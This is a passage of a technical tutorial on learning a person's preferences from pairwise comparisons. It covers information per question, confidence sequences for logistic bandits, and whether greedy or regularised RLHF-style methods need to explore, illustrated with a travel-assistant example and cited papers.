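In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) interpret the formula to mean that the options in a good question differ widely in features but only moderately in utility. They compare a question whose options differ greatly in utility to a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, from which a spectator learns little about either player.

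Three pairs show how the factors combine for θ = (0.8, 0.6). In the first, the options are near-copies, such as two seats on the same train, one slightly roomier and slightly dearer. The second is the flight against the coach. In the third, one trip is far better on both features. The last three columns give β²σ′(βθ·z)|z|², the total information in one answer:

| Pair | z | Utility gap | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 25 |
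|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | (0.02, −0.02) | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Real trade-off | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 156 |
| Plainly better | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.00000001 |

At β = 5, the traveller is almost equally likely to choose either option, whether the choice is between the near-copies or between the flight and the coach. But one answer about the flight and the coach gives the assistant as much information as 1,250 answers about near-copies.

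The total information overstates how useful the question about the plainly better trip is. Its z points the same way as θ, so the answer gives information only about the length of θ and none about its direction, which determines how the traveller trades comfort against price. For the flight and the coach, z is at right angles to θ, so all 6.25 of the information is about direction.

The information from independent answers adds up, and the variance of any unbiased estimate is at least one divided by the total. This is the Cramér–Rao bound, which Li and Xu state for this model. If the assistant knows that θ has length 1, it only has to estimate the angle. After 100 answers to questions like the flight against the coach, the standard error of that angle is at least 11° for β = 1, 2.3° for β = 5 and 0.5° for β = 25. After 100 answers about near-copies at β = 5, it is at least 82°, while the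 whole range from caring only about comfort to caring only about cheapness is 90°. The next section gives upper bounds on the error.

Shen and colleagues note that with many answers, the inverse of the summed matrices approximates the spread of both the maximum likelihood estimate and the posterior, so the two approaches end up agreeing. After the six answers above, with the normal prior, the Laplace approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.37 for the difference between the two weights and 0.95 for their sum. The difference is known more precisely because most of the questions involved a trade-off between comfort and price.

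Since one comparison covers one direction, the assistant needs comparisons in at least as many different directions as there are features. It does not need a chain of comparisons linking every trip to every other, as it would if each trip had a separate unknown score. Li and Xu give an example with two features and four options where two unconnected comparisons are enough to identify both weights. Here, comparing the day train with the sleeper and the flight with the coach would also identify both weights, given enough repetitions of each. The assistant could then predict how the traveller would choose between the sleeper and the coach without having asked about that pair.

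### Saturation

In the table, the information in the third pair falls almost to zero as β grows. The traveller picks the better trip 73% of the time at β = 1, 99.3% at β = 5 and practically always at β = 25. A comparison is saturated when its answer is almost certain beforehand. For large gaps, σ′ shrinks roughly as e^(−β × gap), which soon outweighs the growth in β². Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, describe how an estimate can then be substantially wrong about the size of the gap and still predict nearly the same answers as the true value. If the true gap is 1 and the assistant believes it is 2, then at β = 5 it expects one mistake in 22,000 answers, when the actual rate is one in 150. After 50 answers it would probably have seen no mistakes, and so would have no sign that its estimate was wrong.

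For a pair with a fixed gap, information therefore rises with rationality and then falls. The choice between the day train and the coach, with a gap of 0.28, gives information of 0.07 at β = 1, 1.2 at β = 5 and 0.16 at β = 25. Information peaks when β times the gap is about 2.4, where the person picks the better option 92% of the time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds the same pattern in a model of deliberation that resembles the previous section's glancing procedure. When people demand more evidence before deciding, their choices give more information about close calls but are informative over a narrower range of gaps.

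The paper addresses this by recording how long each decision takes. In its model, doubling the gap from 1 to 2 at β = 5 barely changes the choices but halves the average decision time. Dividing the average choice (counted as +1 or −1) by the average time recovers the gap up to a constant factor, even when the choices alone are saturated. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times reduced how often the system recommended the wrong option. The method assumes that reading the question takes a constant time, which is a strong assumption when the person is distracted.

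Informative questions often involve options nobody would want. Showing the flight and the coach, the two worst trips in the catalogue, adds 0.28 to the regret, seven times as much as showing the day train and the sleeper. But at β = 5 the question about the flight and the coach has an information of 6.25, compared with only 1.2 for the other. Liu and colleagues study a related problem in which the person responds to one option at a time. In their experiments, adding poor but informative options to the catalogue let the system find a good final recommendation much faster, provided it showed them.

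### Ties between unlike options

The best single question about the direction of θ is therefore a choice between two very different options that the person values equally. The assistant would need to know θ to recognise such a pair, so it has to look for one using its current estimate. A later section describes how algorithms do this.

Aiming for ties while ignoring how much the options differ leads to bad questions. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car learning how fast its owner would like to merge into traffic. The car assigns equal probability to every speed from 20 to 30 mph. To halve the range, it could ask whether the owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph, but the owner can't feel the difference, so the answer is useless.

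If the owner never erred, this question would yield a full bit, the most a choice between two options can yield, by revealing which side of 25 mph their ideal speed lies on. So would a choice between 22.5 and 27.5 mph. But suppose the owner does err, with β = 1 and utility falling by 1 for each mph away from the ideal speed. The owner then answers the first question correctly only 55% of the time, and the car gains about 0.007 bits on average. The second question yields about 0.74 bits, roughly a hundred times as much, because an owner whose ideal is, for example, 29 mph will almost always choose 27.5 over 22.5.

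Bıyık and colleagues also tested this on people. They compared a robot that chose questions only for being evenly balanced with one that also accounted for how confidently the person could answer. The first robot's rule is flawed because showing the same clip twice satisfies it perfectly. In two simulated tasks, driving and throwing an object, 15 participants reported significantly more indistinguishable pairs from the first robot.

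The case against near-copies depends on the Boltzmann assumption that β is the same for every pair. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) lists several alternatives, including one that divides the utility gap by the size of the feature difference, so that only the direction of z affects the choice probabilities. Under that model, the near-copies in the table would give 5.5 at β = 5 instead of 0.005, almost as much as the flight against the coach. People seem to behave in both ways. Travellers notice a small difference between printed fares, but drivers don't notice a difference of 0.2 mph. Near-copies are probably uninformative when people have to sense the difference, and much more informative when they can read it.

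Nadagouda and colleagues suggest that people also become unreliable when two options are so different that there is no common ground for comparing them. In their model, the noise grows as options get further from the person's ideal, and the most informative pairs are a moderate distance apart. If that is right, the flight against the coach would give less than 6.25. A designer can check which model fits by asking about pairs whose z has the same direction but different sizes. Halving z halves the log-odds of the person's choice under the Boltzmann model, but leaves them unchanged under the model that considers only direction.

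## How does the system know how wrong its estimate may be?

The Cramér–Rao bound gives the smallest error the assistant can achieve, but before acting on an estimate, the assistant also needs to know how large the error could be. It can use a confidence set, which contains the preference vectors compatible with the answers so far and is constructed to include the true θ with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the risk that the set misses θ is at most 5%.

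### What the set has to guarantee

A textbook 95% confidence region is valid when someone asks a fixed list of questions and analyses the answers once, at the end. An interactive assistant chooses questions based on earlier answers and updates its estimate as new answers arrive, so the 95% guarantee may not hold.

It consults its set after every answer, and each look is another chance to be wrong. If someone recalculates a 95% interval after each of 100 equally informative answers, the interval misses the truth at least once about 37% of the time. If they carry on indefinitely, a miss is certain. The assistant therefore needs a series of sets C₁, C₂, … with a stronger property:

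P(θ is in Cₜ at every round t) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) calls such a series a confidence sequence and uses "confidence set" for a guarantee at one particular number of answers. Much of the bandit literature uses "confidence set" for both. A confidence sequence gives the stronger guarantee. If every set in it contains θ, so does their overlap. Liu and colleagues therefore intersect each new set with all the earlier ones, which adds no risk of excluding θ.

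The assistant also chooses questions based on earlier answers, which can bias simple averages. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to pick the flight or the coach. The assistant asks which they prefer, stops if they pick the flight, and otherwise asks once more. The flight's share of the picks is then 62.5% on average, rather than 50%.

Bae and Lee (2026), in *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions*, explain how choosing questions based on earlier answers undermines the usual proofs. The error in θ̂ is a weighted sum of the noise in the answers, but the weight on an early answer depends on later questions, which depend on that answer. Standard bounds for sums of independent terms therefore don't apply. Proofs can instead use a weaker fact, that the noise in answer i, εᵢ = yᵢ − σ(βθ·zᵢ), averages zero given everything that happened before it, including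 the choice of question. A running sum of such terms is a martingale, and some martingale inequalities hold at all rounds at once, however the assistant picks its questions.

### An ellipsoid around the estimate

At the maximum likelihood estimate the gradient of the log-likelihood is zero. Replacing yᵢ by σ(βθ·zᵢ) + εᵢ in that condition gives

Σ εᵢzᵢ = Σ [σ(βθ̂·zᵢ) − σ(βθ·zᵢ)] zᵢ.

The left side is the accumulated noise, and the right side is the change in the model's predictions caused by the error in θ̂. Each bracket equals β(θ̂ − θ)·zᵢ times a slope of σ between the two points. The flatter σ is, the larger the error in θ̂ needed to balance the noise. Since no slope is below 1/κ, the error is at most κ times the noise.

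To make this precise, let V = Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ, which records how thoroughly the questions have probed each direction, and write ‖v‖_V for √(vᵀVv). Saha and Gopalan take over a result on generalized linear bandits, in which a fixed curve such as σ turns a weighted sum of features into an average payoff. With d features and t answers, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ, at every round after a start-up phase,

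β‖θ̂ − θ‖_V ≤ (κ/2) √((d/2) log(1 + 2t/d) + log(1/δ)).

(In their version, κ is the smallest slope itself, so it appears in the denominator.) The vectors that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid centred on θ̂, which is narrowest in the directions the questions have probed most. The start-up phase lasts until the smallest eigenvalue of V reaches 1, which ensures that the questions have probed every direction.

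Suppose the traveller answers each of the six questions about the four trips 100 times (five times each would complete the start-up phase), in the proportions that the true θ predicts, so that θ̂ = θ. V then has 116 and 160 on its diagonal and −112 off it, and for δ = 0.05 the square root is 3.07. Because θ is unknown, κ has to allow for every preference vector of length 1. The largest feature difference, between the flight and the coach, also has length 1, so β times the gap could be as large as β. A formula in Liu and colleagues' paper then gives κ = 2 + e^β + e^(−β).

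| | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 5.1 | 150 |
| Half-width of the ellipse along the trade-off between comfort and cheapness | 0.49 | 2.9 |
| Half-width along the length of θ | 1.6 | 9.4 |

No two vectors of length 1 are more than 2 apart, so at β = 5 the ellipse contains all of them, and the assistant has ruled none out after 600 answers. Yet by the Cramér–Rao bound, the same answers could be used to estimate the utility gap between the sleeper and the coach with a standard error as low as 0.03, compared with 0.13 at β = 1. At β = 25, κ is about 7 × 10¹⁰.

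Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, trace the problem to combining two worst cases that cannot occur together. The factor ½ in the radius comes from assuming that every answer is as noisy as a coin flip, while κ comes from assuming that every answer is as uninformative as an answer to the most lopsided question. But the variance of an answer equals the slope, σ′(βθ·z), so an answer to a lopsided question gives little information about θ but also adds little noise.

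### Weighting each question by its local slope

The remedy is to measure distance with the summed Fisher information,

H(θ) = β² Σ σ′(βθ·zᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ,

in which each question counts according to its own slope. Faury and colleagues prove a new martingale inequality that bounds the noise relative to its actual variance. After they add a suitable penalty on the length of θ, the bound γ grows roughly as √(d log t) and does not contain κ. The older inequality would have left a factor of √κ.

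Apart from the penalty, the confidence set contains every θ whose predicted feature totals for the chosen options are within γ of the observed totals, measured in units of the noise that this θ would produce.

To turn this into a distance from θ̂, the proof needs to compare slopes at different points without falling back on κ. It uses a property of σ called self-concordance, which here means |σ″(u)| ≤ σ′(u). The slope can therefore change by at most a factor of e when u changes by 1. It follows that the average slope between two points a distance a apart is at least the slope at either end divided by 1 + a. If the assistant knows that β is at most S, and no feature difference is longer than 1, then a is at most 2S, and

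‖θ̂ − θ‖_H(θ) ≤ (1 + 2S) γ.

The linear factor 1 + 2S replaces the exponential factor κ. When S = β, the factor is 11 instead of 150 at β = 5, and 51 instead of 7 × 10¹⁰ at β = 25.

*Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2021) lets the penalty grow with the number of rounds, so the assistant doesn't have to know how long the interaction will last. It also distinguishes κ from a smaller constant that uses only the true θ. In the trip example at β = 5, the largest true gap is 0.28, so the smaller constant is 6.3, while κ is 150. The assistant can't calculate this constant without knowing θ, but weighting by local slopes gives much of the benefit.

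γ also grows with the number of features d, which is a problem when a neural network supplies thousands of them. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) and *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) replace the explicit d with quantities that depend on the questions actually asked, so feature directions that those questions don't use need not widen the set.

### Keeping every vector that fits almost as well

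A log-loss set is defined without geometry. It contains every θ whose log loss, or negative log-likelihood, is within a threshold b of the smallest. Each θ in the set therefore makes the answers at least e^(−b) times as probable as the best fit does. Ben Yahmed et al. and Zhang et al. both use this construction for comparisons, partly because it still applies when utility is not a weighted sum of features.

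The proof that such sets work is short. Take any rival vector θ′, and let M be the probability of the answers so far under θ′ divided by their probability under the true θ. Suppose the person will pick the first option in the next question with probability p under θ and p′ under θ′. The answer multiplies M by p′/p or by (1 − p′)/(1 − p), and on average by

p × p′/p + (1 − p) × (1 − p′)/(1 − p) = 1.

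So M is not expected to grow, whichever question the assistant asks, and neither is its average over a prior fixed in advance. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity of this kind that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the answers under the true θ is more than δ times their average probability under the prior, at every round. By Bayes' rule, a candidate meets this condition exactly when its posterior probability is above δ times its prior probability, so the assistant keeps the candidates for which this holds.

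Each of the four candidates from the previous section has a prior probability of 25%. With δ = 0.05, the assistant drops a candidate when its posterior falls below 1.25%. After the six answers, "comfort only" has fallen to 2%, so all four remain.

For a continuous range of θ, Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, derive the threshold from a uniform prior over all vectors of length up to S, with β folded into θ. Shrink this ball by a factor c towards θ̂. The shrunken copy holds a fraction c^d of the prior, and within it the loss exceeds the minimum by at most 2SLc, where L is the steepest slope of the total loss. The threshold is therefore

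b = log(1/δ) + d log(1/c) + 2SLc,

and the best choice of c gives b = log(1/δ) + d log(2eSL/d). For yes-or-no answers, L is at most (1 + S/2)t. With the 600 answers above, b is 18.6 at β = 1 and 23.5 at β = 5. There is no κ, and β affects the threshold only through a logarithm.

Saturated questions still provide little information, so their answers shrink the set slowly. Zhang and colleagues point out that the average extra loss of a wrong θ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the ones it predicts. Suppose β = 5, and a candidate that overstates a gap by 0.5 is excluded once its total extra loss exceeds the threshold of 23.5. Excluding it takes about 37 answers to that question if the true gap is 0, and about 200 if the true gap is 0.5.

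*Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause, 2023) builds related sets from a running series of estimates and recommends them for problems where the likelihood is well specified. The guarantee for every set here depends on that condition. It covers chance variation in the choices when the person follows the Boltzmann model and the bound on β is correct, so it does not cover a traveller who clicks on whichever trip is on the left.

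### What a Bayesian credible region leaves out

A Bayesian assistant can take the smallest region that holds at least 95% of the posterior. In the example with four candidates, this region leaves out "comfort only" because the other three together hold 98%. The region is smaller than the confidence set because its guarantee is weaker.

If travellers' preference vectors follow the prior, 95% credible regions contain the truth for 95% of travellers, even if the assistant uses earlier answers to choose its questions and decide when to stop. But the 95% is an average over travellers, and the rate can be much lower for someone with unusual tastes. Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the answers so far carry as much information as the prior. For a traveller whose weight is three standard deviations above the prior mean, the 95% region contains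 the true weight only 41% of the time. More answers reduce this problem, but if the assistant keeps recalculating the region indefinitely, then for any particular traveller with a continuous θ, the region will almost certainly exclude the truth at some round.

The construction by Lee and colleagues also uses a prior, but only as a device in the proof. A poor prior can make the set larger, but the guarantee still holds unless the prior excludes the true θ.

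### From a set for θ to an interval for any gap

The assistant usually wants to know which of two trips is better, and by how much. If the confidence set is the ellipsoid ‖θ − θ̂‖_H ≤ r, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

θ·z = θ̂·z ± r √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

for every pair at once, including pairs the assistant has never shown. If the interval lies entirely above zero, the first option is better. The same formula works with V in place of H, once r includes the division by β.

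For a log-loss set, the assistant solves two convex problems to find the largest and smallest values of θ·z in the set. Enclosing the set in an ellipsoid is quicker. Lee and colleagues show that r² = 2(1 + S)b makes the ellipsoid large enough to contain the set when z has length at most 1. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use 2(1 + 2S)b, because the difference between two options of length 1 can have length 2.

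The table shows the half-width of the interval for the gap between the sleeper and the coach after the 600 answers. The true gap is 0.20, and no θ of length 1 could make it larger than 0.92. The calculations use slopes at θ̂ and treat the log loss as quadratic near its minimum.

| Set | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid with κ (Saha and Gopalan) | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| Curvature-weighted set (Faury and colleagues) | 3.0 | 6.0 |
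| Ellipsoid enclosing the log-loss set (Lee and colleagues) | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| Log-loss set itself (Lee and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Textbook 95% interval, valid at one round only | 0.26 | 0.06 |

At β = 5, the log-loss set is almost narrow enough to establish that the sleeper is better. The ellipsoid with κ would need about 30,000 answers to be as narrow as it is at β = 1. The 2020 curvature-weighted set does worst in both columns, despite its better dependence on β, because its penalty and its factor of 1 + 2S widen it considerably at these values. It does better than the ellipsoid with κ at higher rationality. At β = 10 its half-width is 11, compared with 222 for the ellipsoid, though both are too wide to be useful with 600 answers.

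The intervals also differ between pairs. For a new trip that beats an existing one by 0.8 on comfort and 0.6 on cheapness, the enclosing ellipsoid gives an interval 3.3 times as wide as the one for the sleeper and the coach at β = 5. This is because most of the six questions made the person choose between comfort and cheapness.

These intervals cover all pairs simultaneously, so they widen as d grows. An interval for one fixed pair shouldn't need to widen with d, since only the error in one direction matters. Bae and Lee achieve this even with adaptive questions by splitting the answers into two groups. They compute a rough estimate from one group, then use the other to correct it with a single Newton step. The rough estimate fixes the slopes in advance, so the answers used for the correction can't influence their own weights.

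### Which constants are usable

Researchers writing proofs of this kind often aim for the right growth rate and leave large constants in place. Saha and Gopalan's second algorithm, which also avoids the dependence on d, needs a start-up phase whose length grows as κ⁴. For the six trip questions, the formula for that length gives more than four million random comparisons even at β = 1. Their simulations include runs of only 1,500 rounds, so those runs must have used a much shorter phase.

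The log-loss threshold of Ben Yahmed and colleagues has a similar problem. It is

5/2 + 60(2S + 1) log(N(e + log(1 + t))/δ),

where N, the covering number, counts how many distinct utility functions the assistant has to consider. They tested their algorithm for 2,000 rounds with S = 2, and their theorem sets δ to one over the square of the number of rounds. Even with N = 1, the threshold at the end would be about 5,260. The vector θ = 0, which describes a person who chooses by coin flip, has a loss of 2,000 × log 2, or 1,386. A set with this threshold could therefore never exclude the possibility that the person was choosing at random. For linear utility, they state the interval width only up to a constant of proportionality, which leaves the scale for the implementer to choose.

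One common solution is to replace the theoretical radius with a simpler one. In the same experiments, Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran a rival dueling method, CoLSTIM, with its exploration constants set to √(d log T), where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. This value comes from the method's original paper and does not contain κ. For two features and 600 rounds it is 3.6, whereas Saha and Gopalan's radius at β = 5, before dividing by β, is 230.

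Lee and colleagues tested whether exact theoretical constants can work. They simulated a related problem in which the system shows one option at a time and gets a yes-or-no answer. The simulations used two features, 10,000 rounds and values of S between 4 and 10. With no tuning, their log-loss set gave regret among the lowest of the seven methods compared. The version with the enclosing ellipsoid did worse, but it takes less computation because it doesn't need a separate optimisation for each option. RS-GLinCB, a method with strong theoretical guarantees, performed worst. With its exact constants it seems to have kept exploring for the whole run, and Lee and colleagues conclude that anyone using it has to tune them. A randomised method called EVILL did well with a single rule-of-thumb setting, but in additional tests with its theoretical setting it came last or second to last.

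A designer who shrinks the radius by hand gets narrower intervals but loses the proof that they contain the true value. The designer can partly check the smaller set by simulating travellers with known θ and counting how often the set misses θ at any round. The log-loss set of Lee and colleagues avoids this trade-off, but it still needs an upper bound on β, and the guarantee fails if the person is more rational than the bound allows.

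## Does the system have to explore?

The assistant could ignore its confidence set and always show the two trips that look best under its current estimate. With this greedy approach, the traveller never sees a trip that the assistant rates as poor, and the designer doesn't have to set a confidence radius. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, add that exploration burdens the current user mainly for the benefit of later ones. But if only one person uses the assistant, that person also gets the benefit, provided they keep using it long enough.

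### Near-copies and decoys

In a large catalogue, the assistant's two best guesses tend to be almost the same trip. Suppose there are 91 trips, one for each degree of a quarter circle from pure comfort, (1, 0), to pure cheapness, (0, 1). For the traveller with θ = (0.8, 0.6), the trip at 37° is best, with a utility of almost exactly 1. But the assistant has inferred weights of (0.6, 0.8) from earlier answers, so it shows the trips at 53° and 54°.

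These two trips differ by only 0.005 in utility. At β = 5 the traveller picks the 53° trip 50.6% of the time, and the assistant predicts 50.0%. That discrepancy would take about 27,000 answers to reach two standard errors. If the assistant showed the two ends of the catalogue instead, the traveller would pick pure comfort 73% of the time, while the assistant predicts 27%, so about four answers would reveal the mistake. Those four questions would add 1.2 to the regret. The greedy pair adds 0.042 per round, so it reaches the same total after 29 rounds. Exploring is therefore worthwhile for someone who will use the assistant for years, but not for someone planning five trips.

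Small catalogues avoid near-copies, but a greedy learner can still get stuck on the worse option. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the classic example, in which a learner tries two options once each and gets a payoff of 0 or 1 from each. If the better option yields 0 and the worse one yields 1, a greedy learner never tries the better one again.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo generalise this with the idea of a decoy. A decoy is a false account of the options' values that makes an inferior option look best but correctly predicts that option's average payoff. A learner that believes the decoy keeps choosing the inferior option and keeps seeing the payoffs it expects. They prove that when a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one observation of each option has a positive, though possibly tiny, chance of choosing the inferior option forever. When there is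 no decoy, the problem is so easy that any reasonable method succeeds. For a fixed set of options with linear utility, greedy choice fails in almost all cases.

With comparisons, a decoy has to predict the answers to the question that it leads the assistant to ask. Suppose the sleeper and the flight include a meal, and the traveller doesn't care about meals:

| Trip | Comfort | Cheapness | Meal | True utility | Utility under the decoy |
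|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day train | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Sleeper train | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| Coach | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Flight | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The decoy is the preference vector (0.60, 0.70, 0.39), which gives the meal a substantial weight. An assistant that believes it will show the sleeper and the flight. Their utilities differ by 0.20 under both the decoy and the true weights, so the traveller picks the sleeper 73% of the time, as the assistant predicts. Further answers only confirm the estimate, and the regret grows by 0.18 per round. A greedy assistant has no reason to ask about the day train and the sleeper, but a few such questions would reveal the error, because the traveller picks the day train 60% of the time and the predicted rate under the decoy is 24%.

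### Random questions can miss the one that matters

An assistant that picks its questions at random will escape both traps eventually, but it may take too long. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, study a system that collects comparisons to train a chatbot. Their "uniform learner" draws T prompts at random from a pool of N and picks two responses to each by any rule. It fits θ by maximum likelihood, then always gives the response that looks best under that estimate. They use an example with two features to prove that such a learner can end up with a constant loss.

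Every prompt in the example has two possible responses, and the first is always better. At N − 1 ordinary prompts the feature difference is (1, 0), and at one odd prompt it is (−½, √3/2). The preference vector is θ = (½, √3/2), so the utility gap is ½ at every prompt. The proof then has three steps:

1. If T is much smaller than N, the learner probably never draws the odd prompt. The chance of missing it is (1 − 1/N)^T.
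2. Das and colleagues set β = 2 log(N − 1), which makes the person err only once in N answers. All T answers therefore probably favour the first response.
3. Among vectors of length 1, the one that makes those answers most probable is θ̂ = (1, 0). It predicts a gap of −½ at the odd prompt, so the learner gives the wrong response there.

All of this happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. For 10,000 prompts and 100 questions, that is 98%, with β = 18.4.

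The proof assumes near-perfect answers only for convenience. If the person's answers were noisier, the learner could estimate the first weight by asking enough questions, but it would still learn nothing about the second from the ordinary prompts. A fit that penalizes the length of the weight vector would set the second weight to zero and still get the unusual prompt wrong.

How much the failure matters depends on how loss is measured. Das and colleagues score the learner on its worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is only 0.00005, which most chatbot developers would accept. But a person with a fixed catalogue faces the same choice every round, so averaging over rounds doesn't reduce the loss. Suppose one trip out of 100 is unlike all the others and is the best. An assistant that draws its pairs at random has a 67% chance of not showing that trip in 20 questions. If the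 assistant then settles on its estimate, the traveller may never see the trip.

The paper's remedy is to ask about the prompt and pair whose utility gap is most uncertain. In the bad example, this method asks about the odd prompt by the second question at the latest, because a question about an ordinary prompt leaves the second feature as uncertain as before. Das and colleagues prove that the loss under this method shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

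### Randomness from regularisation

Several results from 2025 and 2026 that seem to show exploration is unnecessary concern systems that randomise what they show, and so are greedy in a weaker sense.

In RLHF, developers usually penalise a model for drifting from a reference policy π₀, the model before preference training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference divided by a constant η, so a larger η permits more drift. Given utility estimates u, the policy that maximises expected utility minus the penalty shows option x with probability proportional to π₀(x)e^(ηu(x)). This formula resembles the Boltzmann model, except that the system randomises instead of the person. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the policy changes each option's probability under π₀ by at most a factor of e^η.

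Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, draw the first option from this policy and the second from the reference, refit the utilities to all the answers, and repeat. They call this greedy because it uses the current estimate with no bonus for uncertain options. They prove that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The method learns because every option that the reference might propose continues to appear in the comparisons.

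That regret compares the system with the best randomised policy, and counts the penalty as well as the utility. The table shows what the best policy looks like for the original four trips when the reference picks each with equal probability:

| η | Day train | Sleeper | Coach | Flight | Utility lost per round | e^(2η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% | 22% | 22% | 0.14 | 7 |
| 5 | 46% | 31% | 11% | 11% | 0.09 | 22,000 |
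| 25 | 88% | 12% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 5 × 10²¹ |

Wu and colleagues use η = 1 in their simulations. At that setting, the best policy is hardly better than picking trips at random, which loses 0.16 per round. A system that uses the best policy counts as having no regret, even though it offers the coach or the flight 44% of the time.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) shows why the last column matters. It proves a regret bound for the same algorithm that is proportional to ηe^(2η) and to a power of log T. For a method that adds a bonus for uncertainty, the bound is proportional to ηd or √(dT), whichever is smaller. Here d is the eluder dimension, a measure of how many questions can keep producing answers that the learner couldn't predict from earlier ones. For linear utility, it is roughly the number of features. The greedy bound is therefore better under strong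 regularisation (small η) and much worse under weak regularisation (large η). A small simulation in the paper, with numerical payoffs, three contexts and three options, showed the same pattern. Greedy sampling had lower regret at small and moderate η, and the method with the bonus overtook it as η rose towards 2,000.

A system can randomise for one person with a fixed catalogue as easily as for a million chatbot users, so this assumption can hold in the traveller's case. But the traveller may have little reason to want the system to randomise. A chatbot developer has reasons to stay close to a reference model, while a trip assistant usually has no reference worth staying close to, so regularising it would amount to exploring permanently.

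The reference must also propose the best option often enough. Online DPO likewise relies on its own randomness to explore, and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that if the reference proposes the best option too rarely, the number of answers online DPO needs can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give two examples with three options and no contexts, which is close to the traveller's situation. In the first, option A has utility 1 and options B and C have utility 0. The system draws both options from its current policy and adds a bonus for options whose gap to A is uncertain. If it starts with B against C, the bonus keeps favouring those two, but comparing them gives no information about A. With probability at least 16%, the system stays well short of the best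 policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the utility range to the penalty weight. So a bonus for uncertainty doesn't help if the system then compares the wrong pair.

In the second example, the system draws one option of each pair from a fixed reference, as Wu and colleagues do. Three options are worth 0, 8 and 10 to a person with β = 1, and the reference nearly always proposes the first. The person picks the other two over it 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, so the answers hardly show which of the two is better. In a direct comparison, the person would pick the better one 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove that the system can keep losing utility for up to about 11,000 rounds at these values. Wu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 with β = 1, so their guarantee is for quite an inconsistent person, who never picks the better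 option more than 73% of the time.

### Counting only the top recommendation

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, analyses essentially the same greedy loop using "temperature-zero" regret, which counts only the loss from the option that the current estimate ranks first, regardless of what the system showed. Kang proves that total regret under this definition stays below a constant however long the interaction lasts. He repeated the simulation of Wu and colleagues with 50 runs of 200 rounds at η = 1, 2 and 3, and the loss per round fell to nearly zero before round 100. He concludes that the logarithmic regret in the earlier analysis comes from the policy's deliberate randomness after it has identified the best option.

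The randomised policy still explores here, and the new measure leaves out the burden of exploring. That is reasonable when paid annotators answer the questions and other people use the result, but a traveller who has to look at every pair bears that burden.

The theorem also needs the best option to beat all others by a fixed margin, for every preference vector that the system considers possible. Even with four trips, this excludes travellers who like their top two almost equally. The theorem's constant is also enormous. If utilities lie between −1 and 1, Kang's formula for pairs contains a factor of e^(8η), which is about 26 billion at η = 3. The simulation is therefore much better evidence of fast learning than the theorem.

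### Varied contexts

Greedy choice can also succeed when the situation keeps changing. If trains sell out and fares move, the two best-looking trips will differ in one way this week and another way the next, so the assistant learns about several directions of θ without deliberately exploring. Slivkins and colleagues report that with linear utility, greedy choice succeeds if the contexts are diverse enough and may fail if they vary in only a few dimensions.

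A fixed catalogue supplies none of this variety. Even a changing one may not supply enough, because these theorems concern learners that observe the payoff of one option at a time, not a choice between two. If each week's catalogue is as dense as the one with 91 trips, the greedy pair will be two nearly identical trips every week. The simulations by Wu and colleagues and by Kang use a randomised policy and draw a new context each round, so they don't test one person facing the same options throughout.

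### Exploring without falling below a baseline

For the traveller with a fixed catalogue, then, the system usually has to explore deliberately, and the remaining question is how much exploration the traveller should have to tolerate. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* that someone who repeatedly sees two unappealing options has little reason to keep trusting the system, however informative their answers are. They require the system to perform nearly as well as a trusted baseline, such as the method it replaces.

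Comparisons reveal only differences between utilities, so this requirement can't be stated in total utility. Instead, each option's score is its probability of beating the best available option, which makes the best option's score ½. At every round, the scores of the better option in each pair so far must add up to at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total.

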